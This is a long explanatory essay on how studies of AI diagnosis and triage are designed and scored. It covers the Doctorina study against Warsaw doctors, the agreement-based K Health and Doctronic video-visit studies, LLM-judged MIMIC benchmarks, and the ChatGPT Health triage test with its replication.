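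Knowing the source of an answer should have little effect on whether a reviewer counts "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same diagnosis. It could have more effect on whether the reviewer rates a plan as good or adequate. A reviewer might be stricter with a machine, or more generous to the product of the company behind the study. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which hospital doctors rated advice about equally whatever source they believed it had. This is mildly reassuring, but the study measured attitudes to advice, not how doctors mark colleagues against a sponsor's product.

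The four general-purpose models were tested in early August, 11 weeks after Doctorina and the doctors. Four other reviewers assessed their answers, and one of them marked 104 of the 150 cases. Each reviewer marked all four models' answers to the cases they handled, so the models' scores can fairly be compared with one another. A fair comparison with Doctorina or the doctors also requires the two groups of reviewers to have been equally strict.

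This matters most for close results. Doctorina alone was right in 17 cases and Kimi alone in 12, a lead of five cases for Doctorina. The study's 95% confidence interval for that lead, −4.0 to 10.0 points, includes zero even before allowing for differences between reviewers. Nkansah and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend using a single group of reviewers who don't know the source.

### Six hours in Warsaw

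The eight doctors worked in one room for about six hours on 17 May 2026, and each had 30 cases. That left at most 12 minutes per case to interview the patient by typing and write down a diagnosis, alternatives, tests and treatment. They could not look anything up. They had tried the program on one practice case the day before. An observer with no ties to Doctorina watched the session.

Doctorina's developers, by contrast, built it for typed consultations. *Doctorina MedBench* (Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test by the same company with a similar simulated patient, and mentions a larger collection of cases that the company uses to develop its software. Doctors who were new to the format could have lost points by typing slowly, or by asking several questions at once, some of which the patient then ignored. Tiredness may also have lowered their scores. The researchers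 prepared each set of cases in two orders, so comparing early and late answers would be one way to check for this.

Nkansah and colleagues disclose the conditions of the session and describe the result as a comparison with unaided doctors under them.

The other models were also at a disadvantage because they had a one-line instruction, "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient," while Doctorina had detailed instructions for every stage of the consultation. The company's earlier test shows how much instructions can affect a consultation. Kozlova and colleagues told GPT-5 to imagine being a doctor and make a diagnosis, and it averaged 0.66 exchanges with each patient, compared with Doctorina's 11.85. It still found the right diagnosis in 86.6% of the cases, compared with 91.3% for Doctorina. The researchers therefore say that their result does not establish that Doctorina is better than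 GPT-5 in general.

The Warsaw study treated the competing models more fairly, because it told them to consult the patient and to give answers with the same four parts. Doctorina relied on older models, mainly o3 and GPT-5, yet performed about as well as the newest ones. Its instructions and division of labour probably helped, but confirming that would require testing o3 and GPT-5 on the same cases without them.

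### Decisions in the company's hands

Doctorina went through the 150 cases four times. The development lead identified two runs as using the wrong software version, and Nkansah and colleagues excluded them. For the main results, they chose whichever of the remaining two runs had fewer technical failures. They acknowledge that this choice tended to raise Doctorina's scores, since a failure counted as zero.

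| Doctorina's lead over the doctors, in points | Main run | Other eligible run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right main diagnosis | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Right or a listed alternative | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| Tests | 22.6 | 18.3 |
| Treatment | 22.6 | 16.9 |

The choice of run has little effect on the diagnostic comparison with the doctors but more on the comparison with Claude Opus 5. In the main run, Doctorina's treatment score was 2.9 points lower than Claude's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other run, it was 8.3 points lower, with an interval of 4.0 to 12.8.

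Doctorina's results also varied between its two runs. In 22 of the 150 cases, one run named the right diagnosis and the other missed it or failed to finish. Doctorina and Kimi differed on 29 cases, so much of the apparent difference between the two products could be variation that would appear if either were tested again. Kimi and the other rivals ran only once, so their variation between runs can't be measured from this study.

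Six of the nine researchers declared ties to Doctorina, and one of them is its co-founder and chief medical officer. The other three declared no competing interests. People from the company helped to design the study, run it and analyse the results. Outsiders wrote the cases, and the eight doctors played no part in developing the product. Nkansah and colleagues also report results unfavourable to the product, including higher scores for Claude Opus 5 on tests and treatment.

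The company's involvement is most worrying where a small judgement can change the result. Excluding a run, writing a rival's one-line prompt or briefing reviewers could move a score by a few points, enough to change the order of Doctorina, Kimi and Claude. Such choices are less likely to explain the whole 25-point lead over the doctors. The researchers have published the coded ratings and analysis code, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. They would need the consultations to check the ratings themselves, and the company shares those only on request and under a confidentiality agreement.

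### Why 150 cases do not make up for eight doctors

The doctors' 57.0% comes from 240 consultations, but only eight doctors held them, five specialists and three in training. When Nkansah and colleagues compared each doctor with Doctorina on that doctor's own 30 cases, Doctorina's lead ranged from 6.7 points (two cases) to 46.7 points (14 cases).

The study's 95% confidence interval for the average lead is 17.7 to 32.7 points. Nkansah and colleagues calculated it by working out the lead 10,000 times, each time using 150 cases drawn at random from the original 150, with repeats allowed. Each case kept the same doctors' answers, so the interval estimates how much the lead might vary with different cases but the same eight doctors, as they acknowledge. An interval for doctors in general would need to be wider.

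The uncertainty in the average lead has roughly two parts:

variance of the average ≈ (variance among doctors) / 8 + (variance among cases) / 150

Adding cases shrinks only the second part. The first part would be just as large with 10,000 cases and the same eight doctors.

A partly invented example shows the possible effect. Suppose Doctorina's leads over the eight doctors were 6.7, 13.3, 16.7, 23.3, 23.3, 30.0, 40.0 and 46.7 points. The lowest and highest figures are real, and the six between them are made up so that the average is 25.0. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 13.5 points, which divided by the square root of eight gives a standard error of 4.8. For a sample of eight, a 95% interval extends about 2.36 standard errors each way, or 11.2 points, so it runs from about 14 to 36.

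Because each doctor saw only 30 cases, these leads partly reflect chance in which cases each doctor saw. Even eight equally skilled doctors might differ by 25 or 30 points from lowest to highest, so the observed range of 40 points doesn't prove that their skill varied greatly. The example also treats the eight results as independent, although six of the doctors each saw the same cases as another doctor. Still, with an interval of 14 to 36 points, Doctorina is clearly ahead of doctors like these under the conditions of the test, though the size of its lead is less certain.

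Radiologists have studied this problem for decades, because they often compare ways of reading the same scans. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, work through a comparison of two kinds of heart and chest imaging. With five radiologists, the study would need 126 patients to draw a conclusion about only those five, and 213 to draw one that also applies to similar radiologists. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not be enough for the broader conclusion.

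Ignoring the variation among doctors can change a study's conclusion. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, reanalysed a well-known study in which a program called CheXNet had appeared significantly better than four radiologists at finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. The program scored 0.77 and the radiologists 0.73, but the radiologists' interval ran from 0.66 to 0.83, so the evidence for a real difference was weak. Doctorina's lead is much larger than CheXNet's and would probably remain after the same kind of analysis.

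*Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of imaging research, found a median of six readers per study, so a group of eight doctors is not unusually small. But a study can include more doctors without giving each one more work. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), a study of throat disease, 32 clinicians each assessed 25 patients, and the main analysis allowed for variation among both clinicians and patients.

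Even that kind of analysis assumes that the doctors in the study are representative of Polish family doctors. Nkansah and colleagues recruited them through professional contacts and kept no record of how many they approached or why some declined. Those who agreed to spend six hours typing to a simulated patient may have been better or worse at it than the average Polish family doctor, and confidence intervals don't correct for this selection bias.

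## When the treating doctor's diagnosis is the answer key

Studies of real consultations avoid the simulated patients used in the Warsaw test, but they lack a case writer who knows the right answer. Two American studies compared an AI system with the clinicians who treated the same patients by video, and both first measured how often the two agreed. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) found full agreement in 56.8% of 461 visits. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) found the same main diagnosis in 81% of 500 visits and compatible treatment in 99.2%. Neither study established what was wrong with the patients, so none of these figures measures accuracy.

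### Two studies of video visits

Zeltzer and colleagues studied Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic whose AI comes from the company K Health. The AI combines several statistical models, trained on clinic records, with rules based partly on guidelines, and is not a language model. Hayat and colleagues tested Doctronic, which uses more than 100 language models in different roles. All eight researchers own shares in the company that makes Doctronic.

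| | K Health at Cedars-Sinai | Doctronic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits | 461, June to July 2024 | 500 in a row, March 2025 |
| What the AI had | Answers to about 25 questions, and the patient's medical record | A typed conversation with the patient |
| What the clinician had as well | A video visit | A video visit |
| The AI's advice | On screen, if the doctor scrolled down | Given to the clinician before the visit |
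| Who or what judged agreement | Fixed rules applied to the records | GPT-4 |
| Human review | All 199 disagreements and 85 of the 262 agreements | 97 disagreements about the main diagnosis |
| Reviewers | Two or three doctors per visit | One doctor |

The Cedars-Sinai patients were adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. Zeltzer and colleagues chose these complaints because an earlier study had found the AI accurate on them. That study also relied largely on agreement with clinicians, who agreed with the AI's first diagnosis in 60.9% of cases and with at least one of its diagnoses in 84.2%, according to *Mayo study* in Becker's Hospital Review. Zeltzer and colleagues also left out 133 visits, about one in five of those with complete records, in which the AI withheld its advice because it could not confidently determine whether the patient needed emergency care.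 The results therefore cover the patients for whom the system was likely to do best.

Doctronic's patients had a median age of 39, and their most common conditions were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. Some of the clinicians were licensed practitioners other than physicians.

The difference between 56.8% and 99.2% comes mostly from the definition of agreement. At Cedars-Sinai, a visit counted as agreement only if the AI and the doctor matched on the group of diagnoses, the drug and its dose, the type of laboratory tests and any referral.

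Hayat and colleagues gave GPT-4 much looser instructions. Two treatment plans could match even if one was a single sentence and the other was much longer. "Leg swelling" counted as consistent with deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, although swelling is a symptom with many causes. "Gallstones" counted as consistent with cholecystitis, whereas the Munich researchers had marked Meditron wrong for that answer. GPT-4 also rated how similar a doctor's understanding of the patient would be after reading each of the two notes, and the average was only 6.1 out of 10.

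### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose a model and a doctor each decide whether 1,000 patients have a certain disease. The model is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 85%, and their errors are independent. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78

If the doctor's decisions are the answer key, the doctor scores 100% by construction and the model scores 78%, even though the model is more accurate. A model that was right about every patient would score only 85%, because it would be marked wrong whenever the doctor was wrong.

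Shared errors have the opposite effect. A model and a doctor may both miss a disease because the patient left out a symptom, or because the disease looks like a more common one. The doctor may also read the model's advice and adopt its mistake. The table compares independent errors with two other possibilities.

| Of 1,000 patients | Independent errors | Doctor adopts the model's answer in 40% of disagreements | Doctor shares every error the model makes |
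| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 765 | 819 | 850 |
| Only the model right | 135 | 81 | 50 |
| Only the doctor right | 85 | 51 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 49 | 100 |
| Agreement | 78% | 86.8% | 95% |
| Model's real accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Doctor's real accuracy | 85% | 87% | 85% |

The model is equally accurate in all three columns, but its score against the doctor's diagnosis ranges from 78% to 95%. In the middle column, the advice helps the doctor overall but also causes 34 new errors. Agreement rises both when the advice corrects the doctor and when it misleads them, so we can't tell from a higher score which has happened.

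When there are many possible diagnoses, two wrong answers usually differ, so independent errors would produce agreement closer to 76.5%. When the model and the doctor make the same mistake, the mistake probably has a common cause.

### When the AI's advice enters the answer key

The middle column shows incorporation bias, because the model's judgement helped form the reference standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that this bias often happens when the standard is a clinician's judgement, since clinicians tend to use the test under study to reach their diagnosis.

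Doctronic's study was particularly vulnerable to the AI influencing the clinician's diagnosis, and the sample notes that Hayat and colleagues published show how this can happen. For a 66-year-old woman with a white coating in her throat, Doctronic suggested thrush, a fungal infection, and proposed a mouth rinse. The clinician agreed and wrote a prescription with the same concentration, dose and wording as Doctronic's note, changing only "7-14 days" to 14. The diagnosis was probably right, because the clinician had learned that the patches could be scraped off and that the woman had just taken an antibiotic, which can bring on thrush. But the clinician's matching prescription is not independent evidence that Doctronic chose well.

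Another patient, aged 41, had a sore throat. Doctronic ranked a viral infection first. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep throat, a bacterial infection, and diagnosed the patient with it too. But under "Plan", the clinician wrote "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient". The intake appears to be Doctronic's note, so when GPT-4 marked the two treatment plans as consistent, it was partly comparing Doctronic's plan with itself.

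Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may have influenced the clinicians, and write that "the findings show agreement, not accuracy". But Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test* gives the 81% under the heading "Diagnostic Accuracy".

We can't tell how much the advice raised agreement in either study, because neither recorded which clinicians had read it. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which tested a chatbot called AMIE before urgent-care visits, doctors reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. Comparing agreement in such visits with agreement in the rest would give a rough idea of the effect, although doctors who had no time to read may have differed in other ways. Withholding the advice from a random half of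 the clinicians would be more reliable.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

The usual remedy is to have an expert decide who was right when the AI and the clinician disagree. Hayat and colleagues asked one physician to do this for 97 visits. (The 405 reported matches out of 500 leave only 95, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

| The physician's verdict | Visits |
| --- | --- |
| Doctronic better | 35 |
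| Clinician better | 9 |
| Same diagnosis in different words | 36 |
| Impossible to decide | 17 |

The abstract calls the diagnoses in the last two groups "equivalent", which is true of the 36 but not of the 17. Counting the 36 as matches would raise agreement on the main diagnosis to about 88%.

In principle, this kind of review can show whether the model or the doctor is more accurate. If their errors are independent, a perfect reviewer of the 220 disagreements in the example would find the model right in 135 and the doctor right in 85. That lead of 50 patients is the model's true lead across all the cases, because those in which both are right or both are wrong don't change the difference.

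The review can't show how accurate the model or the doctor is, because the reviewer never sees the patients with the most to lose, those to whom both gave the same wrong diagnosis. If researchers count every agreement as correct, a model that is right in 90% of cases appears to be right in 91.5%. The apparent figure rises to 94.9% when the doctor adopts 40% of the model's conflicting answers, and to 100% when the doctor shares all the model's errors.

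Researchers who study other diagnostic tests call this partial verification. *Diagnostic value of C-reactive protein to rule out infectious complications* reviews studies of a blood test for infections after abdominal surgery. In most of them, only patients with raised inflammatory markers or suspicious symptoms had a scan. An infection that caused neither could have gone unnoticed, making the blood test look better at ruling out infections than it is.

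Hayat and colleagues report that Doctronic's notes never introduced a potentially harmful error in the disagreements. For the other 80% or so of visits, the evidence of safety comes mainly from GPT-4's comparison of the two notes, which would not reveal a dangerous plan that appeared in both.

Doctronic's lead over the clinicians also depends entirely on the reviewer, a physician who recognised Doctronic's notes within a few pairs. Reversing 13 of the physician's verdicts would turn the 35 to 9 lead into a tie. The missing information is a smaller threat to the result than reviewer bias, because Doctronic would still have led by 35 to 26 if the clinicians had been right in all 17 undecided visits.

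### What a sample of the agreements revealed

Zeltzer and colleagues reviewed all the disagreements and a random sample of 85 of the 262 agreements, giving each sampled agreement a weight of about three to represent the full set. Two doctors read the patient's answers and the transcript of the video visit, spending about 20 minutes on each case. They rated the AI's advice and the treating doctor's decisions separately, and a third doctor joined them when their ratings were far apart.

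| Rating | AI | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI was rated higher than the doctor in 20.8% of visits and lower in 11.3%. When the AI did better, the doctor had often skipped a test or prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic. When the doctor did better, the AI had often sent someone to an emergency department needlessly, or the patient had told the doctor something different from what they told the AI. The AI was rated higher more often even though it had less information, since it could not revise its advice after the video visit.

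Reviewers rated both the AI's advice and the doctor's decisions as inadequate or potentially harmful in about 5.4% of visits. If poor ratings had been independent, we would expect 13.9% × 20.7%, or 2.9%. This suggests that errors tend to coincide, though some of the excess may come from strict reviewers who marked both down. The published table also doesn't separate agreements from disagreements, so in some of these visits the AI and the doctor may have made different mistakes. Even so, the 5.4% figure gives an idea of what a review confined to disagreements could miss.

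The sample of 85 is too small to rule out rare but serious shared errors. Even if none of the 85 cases had contained one, the true rate among agreements could have been as high as about 3.5%, by the common rule of dividing three by the number of cases.

Several features of the study weaken the evidence for the AI's ten-point lead in optimal ratings. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and employees of K Health, which paid for the study, took part in the review. The top rating required treatment that followed guidelines, and the AI had guideline rules built in. The reviewers needed a third opinion for 114 of the 199 disagreements. Their final ratings agreed well (κ = 0.76), but they gave those ratings after discussing the difficult cases.

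American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *AI diagnoses slightly more accurate than those of human physicians* turned these ratings into a claim about accuracy. The study supports a narrower claim that, for common complaints on which the AI was confident, reviewers preferred its overall advice more often than they preferred the doctors' decisions.

### Finding out who was right

One of Doctronic's patients, a 42-year-old woman, had pain in her left side a week after finishing treatment for a urinary infection. Doctronic suggested kidney stones as the likely cause and proposed urine tests and a scan. The clinician recorded "flank pain", advised ibuprofen and told her what to watch for. The reviewer preferred Doctronic's note, but nobody knows whether she had a stone. The scan could have shown whether she did, and a phone call a few weeks later might have helped settle it too.

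Definitive tests give the clearest answers where they exist. For example, a throat culture can identify strep, and a urine culture can identify a urinary infection. For the test to be a fair reference standard, researchers have to test all patients or a random sample of them, including those whom the AI and the doctor agree are well. This is hard to justify for invasive tests and scans that use radiation.

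Follow-up is easier to offer to everyone, and it can reveal errors that all the reviewers share. If a patient diagnosed with a cold is admitted to hospital with pneumonia three days later, that is strong evidence against the original diagnosis, although the pneumonia may have developed after the first visit. Recovery is weaker evidence that a diagnosis was right, because most people with sore throats and blocked sinuses get better either way, and antibiotics can cure an infection that nobody identified. Follow-up is therefore better for finding dangerous mistakes than for determining whether a sore throat was viral.

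If experts reviewed every case blind, they would find the shared errors that are visible in the notes. Both research teams found blinding impractical because the AI's output looked so different from the clinicians'. But Brodeur and colleagues had software reduce every list to plain disease names, and researchers could do something similar with drugs, tests and referrals.

The reviewers should also form their own opinion before they see anyone's answer. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, a plan for a study of bowel scans, explains that showing a panel the results of the test under study can inflate the test's measured accuracy, while hiding them can leave the panel without information it needs. One solution is to record the panel's opinion before and after it sees the results. This also works when an AI interviews the patient, since reviewers can read what the patient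 said before they read the AI's conclusion. Reviewers also need to be able to answer "can't tell". Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, in a contribution to *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)* (2018), warn that forcing a panel into yes-or-no decisions can bias the measured accuracy.

### Counting only "clearly inferable" conditions

The treating doctors' diagnoses can also be too demanding an answer key, because the doctors may have known things that are missing from the record. In *Towards Evaluating the Diagnostic Ability of LLMs*, a preprint first posted in 2024, Sarvari and Al-fagih excluded diagnoses that relied on such information. In the latest version (2025), they report that GPT-4o missed only 0.5% of the conditions that were "clearly inferable" from hospital records, and 0.2% when it could look up normal laboratory values.

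The researchers used 1,000 random admissions from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, whereas the Munich study had selected admissions by discharge diagnosis. The answer key was the patients' billing codes, about 14 per patient and 14,403 in all, but only 7,604 of these counted. GPT-4o with the laboratory values found 7,586 conditions, or 99.8% of those that counted but 52.7% of all the codes.

The true performance lies somewhere between those figures. It is reasonable to exclude codes that are not diagnoses, such as homelessness, and conditions that no one could diagnose from the records, such as an irregular heartbeat when there is no heart tracing. But the procedure excluded such conditions only when the tested model missed them. Sarvari and Al-fagih explain in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (2025), the later journal version, that a language model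 acting as judge first checked whether the tested model had named the condition or something closely related, and counted a hit if it had. Otherwise, the judge assessed whether the condition could have been inferred, and dropped it from the calculation if it could not. Lucky guesses therefore still counted as hits.

Suppose a patient group has 100 recorded conditions, 70 of which a careful doctor could infer. A model names 55 of those 70 and guesses five of the other 30. On the 70 alone, it scores 79%. Under the study's rule, a perfect judge would count 60 hits and 15 misses, for a score of 80%. The rule therefore barely distorts the score if the judge is accurate. But if the judge wrongly excuses 10 of the 15 misses, the score rises to 60 out of 65, or 92%.

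The choice of judge mattered a great deal. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, one version of GPT-4o scored between 99.3% and 99.5%. With the stricter GPT-4.1 as the judge and the same instructions for the diagnosis, it scored 93.0%, which means at least ten times as many misses. GPT-4 Turbo had credited a model with diagnosing ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, because the model had mentioned heart failure. GPT-4.1 excluded ventricular tachycardia because the record had no heart tracing. For the same patients, GPT-4.1 also counted different numbers of "inferable" conditions depending on which model was being tested, 5,045 for o4-mini and 5,921 for Gemini 2.5.

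The score did not penalize wrong diagnoses, and one version of the instructions told the models to "suggest as many potential diagnoses as possible". Peer reviewers asked for a comparison with physicians who had only the same data. Sarvari and Al-fagih replied in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models”* (2025) that they had listed the lack of this comparison as a limitation. Without it, we can't tell whether 99.8% is better or worse than a doctor would score.

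*Accuracy Evaluation of GPT-Assisted Differential Diagnosis in Emergency Department*, by contrast, gave GPT-4 the first day's emergency notes for 3,000 admissions and required it to match the categories of all the discharge diagnoses, which averaged about 16 per patient. GPT-4 matched every one in 0.62% of admissions and at least one in 64%. This standard penalises a model for not naming conditions that the hospital may have discovered only later in the stay. It would be better to have doctors decide which conditions the record supports before they see any answers, and then score every model and every doctor against that same list.

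## The ChatGPT Health triage test and its replication

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for the public's medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage advice. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February and reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. The American Academy of Family Physicians passed the figure on to doctors in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

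The 51.6% under-triage rate comes from four vignettes. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) later tested six other models on the same vignettes. Those models under-triaged between 17% and 50% of the time, depending on the question's wording and the required answer format.

### Sixty vignettes and four letters

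Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version has only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other adds measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. They sent each of the 60 vignettes to ChatGPT Health in 16 variants and got 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms.

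ChatGPT Health had to explain its advice in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state how confident it was:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

It had to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

One of the researchers collected guidelines for every scenario. That researcher and two other physicians on the team then independently chose the correct triage level (κ = 0.90) and settled their differences by discussion. They accepted only one level for 30 vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other 30, which were C and D in 24 cases. No physicians took the test for comparison. The table covers the 30 vignettes with a single right answer.

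| Right answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Too little urgency | Too much urgency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The confidence ratings would not have helped a patient spot the errors. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which used a similar four-level scale, found 23 under-triaged emergencies with a confidence rating, and the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all of them.

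### The four vignettes behind the headline

The 64 responses in the last row concern only two patients, one with worsening asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies.

| Under-triaged responses | With measurements | Symptoms only |
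| --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta (added later) | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient 87.5% of the time and the diabetic patient 15.6% of the time. The headline figure is the average of these two rates and is not close to either. Adding a third disease with the same number of responses could have moved the average to anywhere between 34% and 68%.

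Across all six emergencies, 33 of 192 responses (17.2%) were under-triaged. This figure is no better an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because it depends on how many textbook cases the researchers chose to add. They also tested the added cases more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the model. The contrast between the two groups of cases is more informative than any average. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior researcher, said the chatbot got textbook emergencies right and had trouble where there was an "element of time".

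The 16 variants do little to make up for the small number of diseases, just as extra cases could not make up for having only eight doctors in the Warsaw study. One peer reviewer observed that the variants had barely changed the chatbot's advice, so they did not really amount to 960 separate tests.

The over-triage figure has a similar weakness. Of the 83 responses that were too urgent for a patient who could stay at home, 31 concern a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding. The correct response in the answer key is to monitor this at home, but ChatGPT Health nearly always advised seeing a doctor. Many doctors would probably not object to that advice.

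A banner linking to a crisis line was clearly unreliable, which is a serious problem. It appeared at least once in only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. Medical Economics quotes Nadkarni describing these alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the counts are weak evidence that the banner appeared more often when the danger was lower. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had thought of a method, 23 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 responses to a patient with passive thoughts. All 16 in the first group came from one vignette, and all 23 in the second came from one scenario.

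### Why the asthma patient counted as an emergency

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses, and in all 28 ChatGPT Health chose C. If the physicians had accepted C or D for the asthma patient, as they did for 24 other vignettes, all 28 would have been correct. Ketoacidosis would then have been the only remaining emergency, with an under-triage rate of 15.6%.

The patient is 36, has been wheezing more and more for 12 hours, and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only brief relief, but can still speak in full sentences. In the version with measurements, blood oxygen is slightly low at 93–94%, and peak flow (the fastest the patient can blow out air) is 62% of their personal best.

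The researchers' guideline supplement, *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, bases the D on the inhaler's failure to help. Its main source is a US government action plan for people with asthma. Patients whose quick-relief medicine has not helped are in the plan's "Red Zone" and should call their doctor immediately. They should go to hospital if they are still in the Red Zone after 15 minutes and have not reached the doctor. The supplement's rationale leaves out the last condition. It also counts 12 hours of worsening symptoms towards a criterion that requires 24. The second source is a British guideline under which failure to respond to treatment "may warrant hospital referral", but the supplement treats referral as required.

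Both guidelines are hard to reconcile with waiting a day or two, so C is a poor answer if the patient takes it literally. But the action plan's first step is to contact a doctor now, which isn't one of the four options. D is a reasonable choice for a chatbot that can't know whether the doctor will answer, but the guidelines don't establish that it is the only acceptable one.

The study's documents are also inconsistent about the patient's carbon dioxide level, which can rise when breathing starts to fail. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that ChatGPT Health identified the raised level and then gave reasons to discount it, and a note in their supplementary tables treats the level as a sign of impending respiratory failure. The guideline supplement describes the same value, 46, as normal for blood from a vein and irrelevant to the triage decision. Digital Health Insights repeated the first interpretation,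 reporting that the patient had signs of early respiratory failure and that ChatGPT Health described the danger but then advised waiting.

The diabetic patient's case has a smaller discrepancy. The supplementary tables state that the laboratory results meet the criteria for ketoacidosis, but the guideline supplement shows that they fall just short of the 2024 criteria. For example, ketones are 2.8 and the threshold is 3.0. This D is easier to defend, because ketoacidosis usually develops in less than 24 hours and an appointment in two days could come too late.

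The physicians were more lenient in other cases. They accepted C, which allows up to 48 hours, for a patient who may have had two brief, stroke-like attacks in a week, even though they cited British guidance that calls for assessment within 24 hours. They also accepted C for a patient whose sodium was so low that correcting it safely requires blood tests every four to six hours, which is impossible outside a hospital, according to the supplement. They usually reasoned that the right triage level depends on whether the patient can get fast outpatient care, which a chatbot cannot check. The right level for the asthma patient also depends on this.

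The high kappa shows only that three colleagues using the same guidelines usually chose the same triage level. Outside doctors might have agreed less often.

### One asthma case, with and without a forced letter

Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspected that the test's format caused many of the errors. In their first study, posted in March 2026, they tested five models on 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a physician's direction. Accuracy was 63.6% when the models had to follow rules like those in the original study, and 70.1% when the message read like one from a patient and the models could answer in their own words.

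The effect was largest for an asthma case, which the researchers gave to each model 25 times in each format. The table shows how often the models recommended emergency care.

| Model | One letter | Free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Three models were able to identify that this patient needed to go to hospital, but they usually chose a letter that stood for less urgent care. If the test had accepted only letters, their answers would have looked like poor medical judgement.

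The result did not hold for other descriptions of asthma. When the researchers shortened the patient's message to a minimum, all five models chose the emergency letter in every run. On the Mount Sinai team's own symptoms-only asthma vignette, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency letter in all 16 variants, but none of its four free-text answers counted as an emergency recommendation. Requiring a letter can therefore make a model look worse than its free-text advice would on one vignette and better on another.

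### The original 60 cases again

The second study was a closer replication. Fraile Navarro and colleagues took the plain variant of each of the 60 original vignettes, without any remark from family or obstacle to care, and gave it to six models. The researchers rewrote each vignette as a patient might type it, keeping the facts the same. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight. Two language models assigned each free-text answer to one of the four triage levels.

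| Accuracy on 60 vignettes | One letter | Free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

This time natural conversation scored worst. The patient's wording and free-text answers each did little harm alone, but together they lowered accuracy by 3.1 points compared with the original prompt. Requiring the model to answer the same patient message with a letter raised accuracy by 5.7 points.

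The two studies differed in several ways that can explain the reversal. The first used sparse scenarios, and its shortest messages left out measurements, while the second kept every fact from the original vignettes. The first also changed the instructions and the answer format together, so it could not separate their effects. Fraile Navarro and colleagues considered the use of adjudicators the most important explanation. A program can read a letter directly, but adjudicators have to decide which letter matches a paragraph of advice, and they can rate a careful answer as less urgent than it was.

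They changed their conclusion accordingly. Earlier versions of the paper were titled "Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure". The current title is "Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure". They also withdrew the general claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage.

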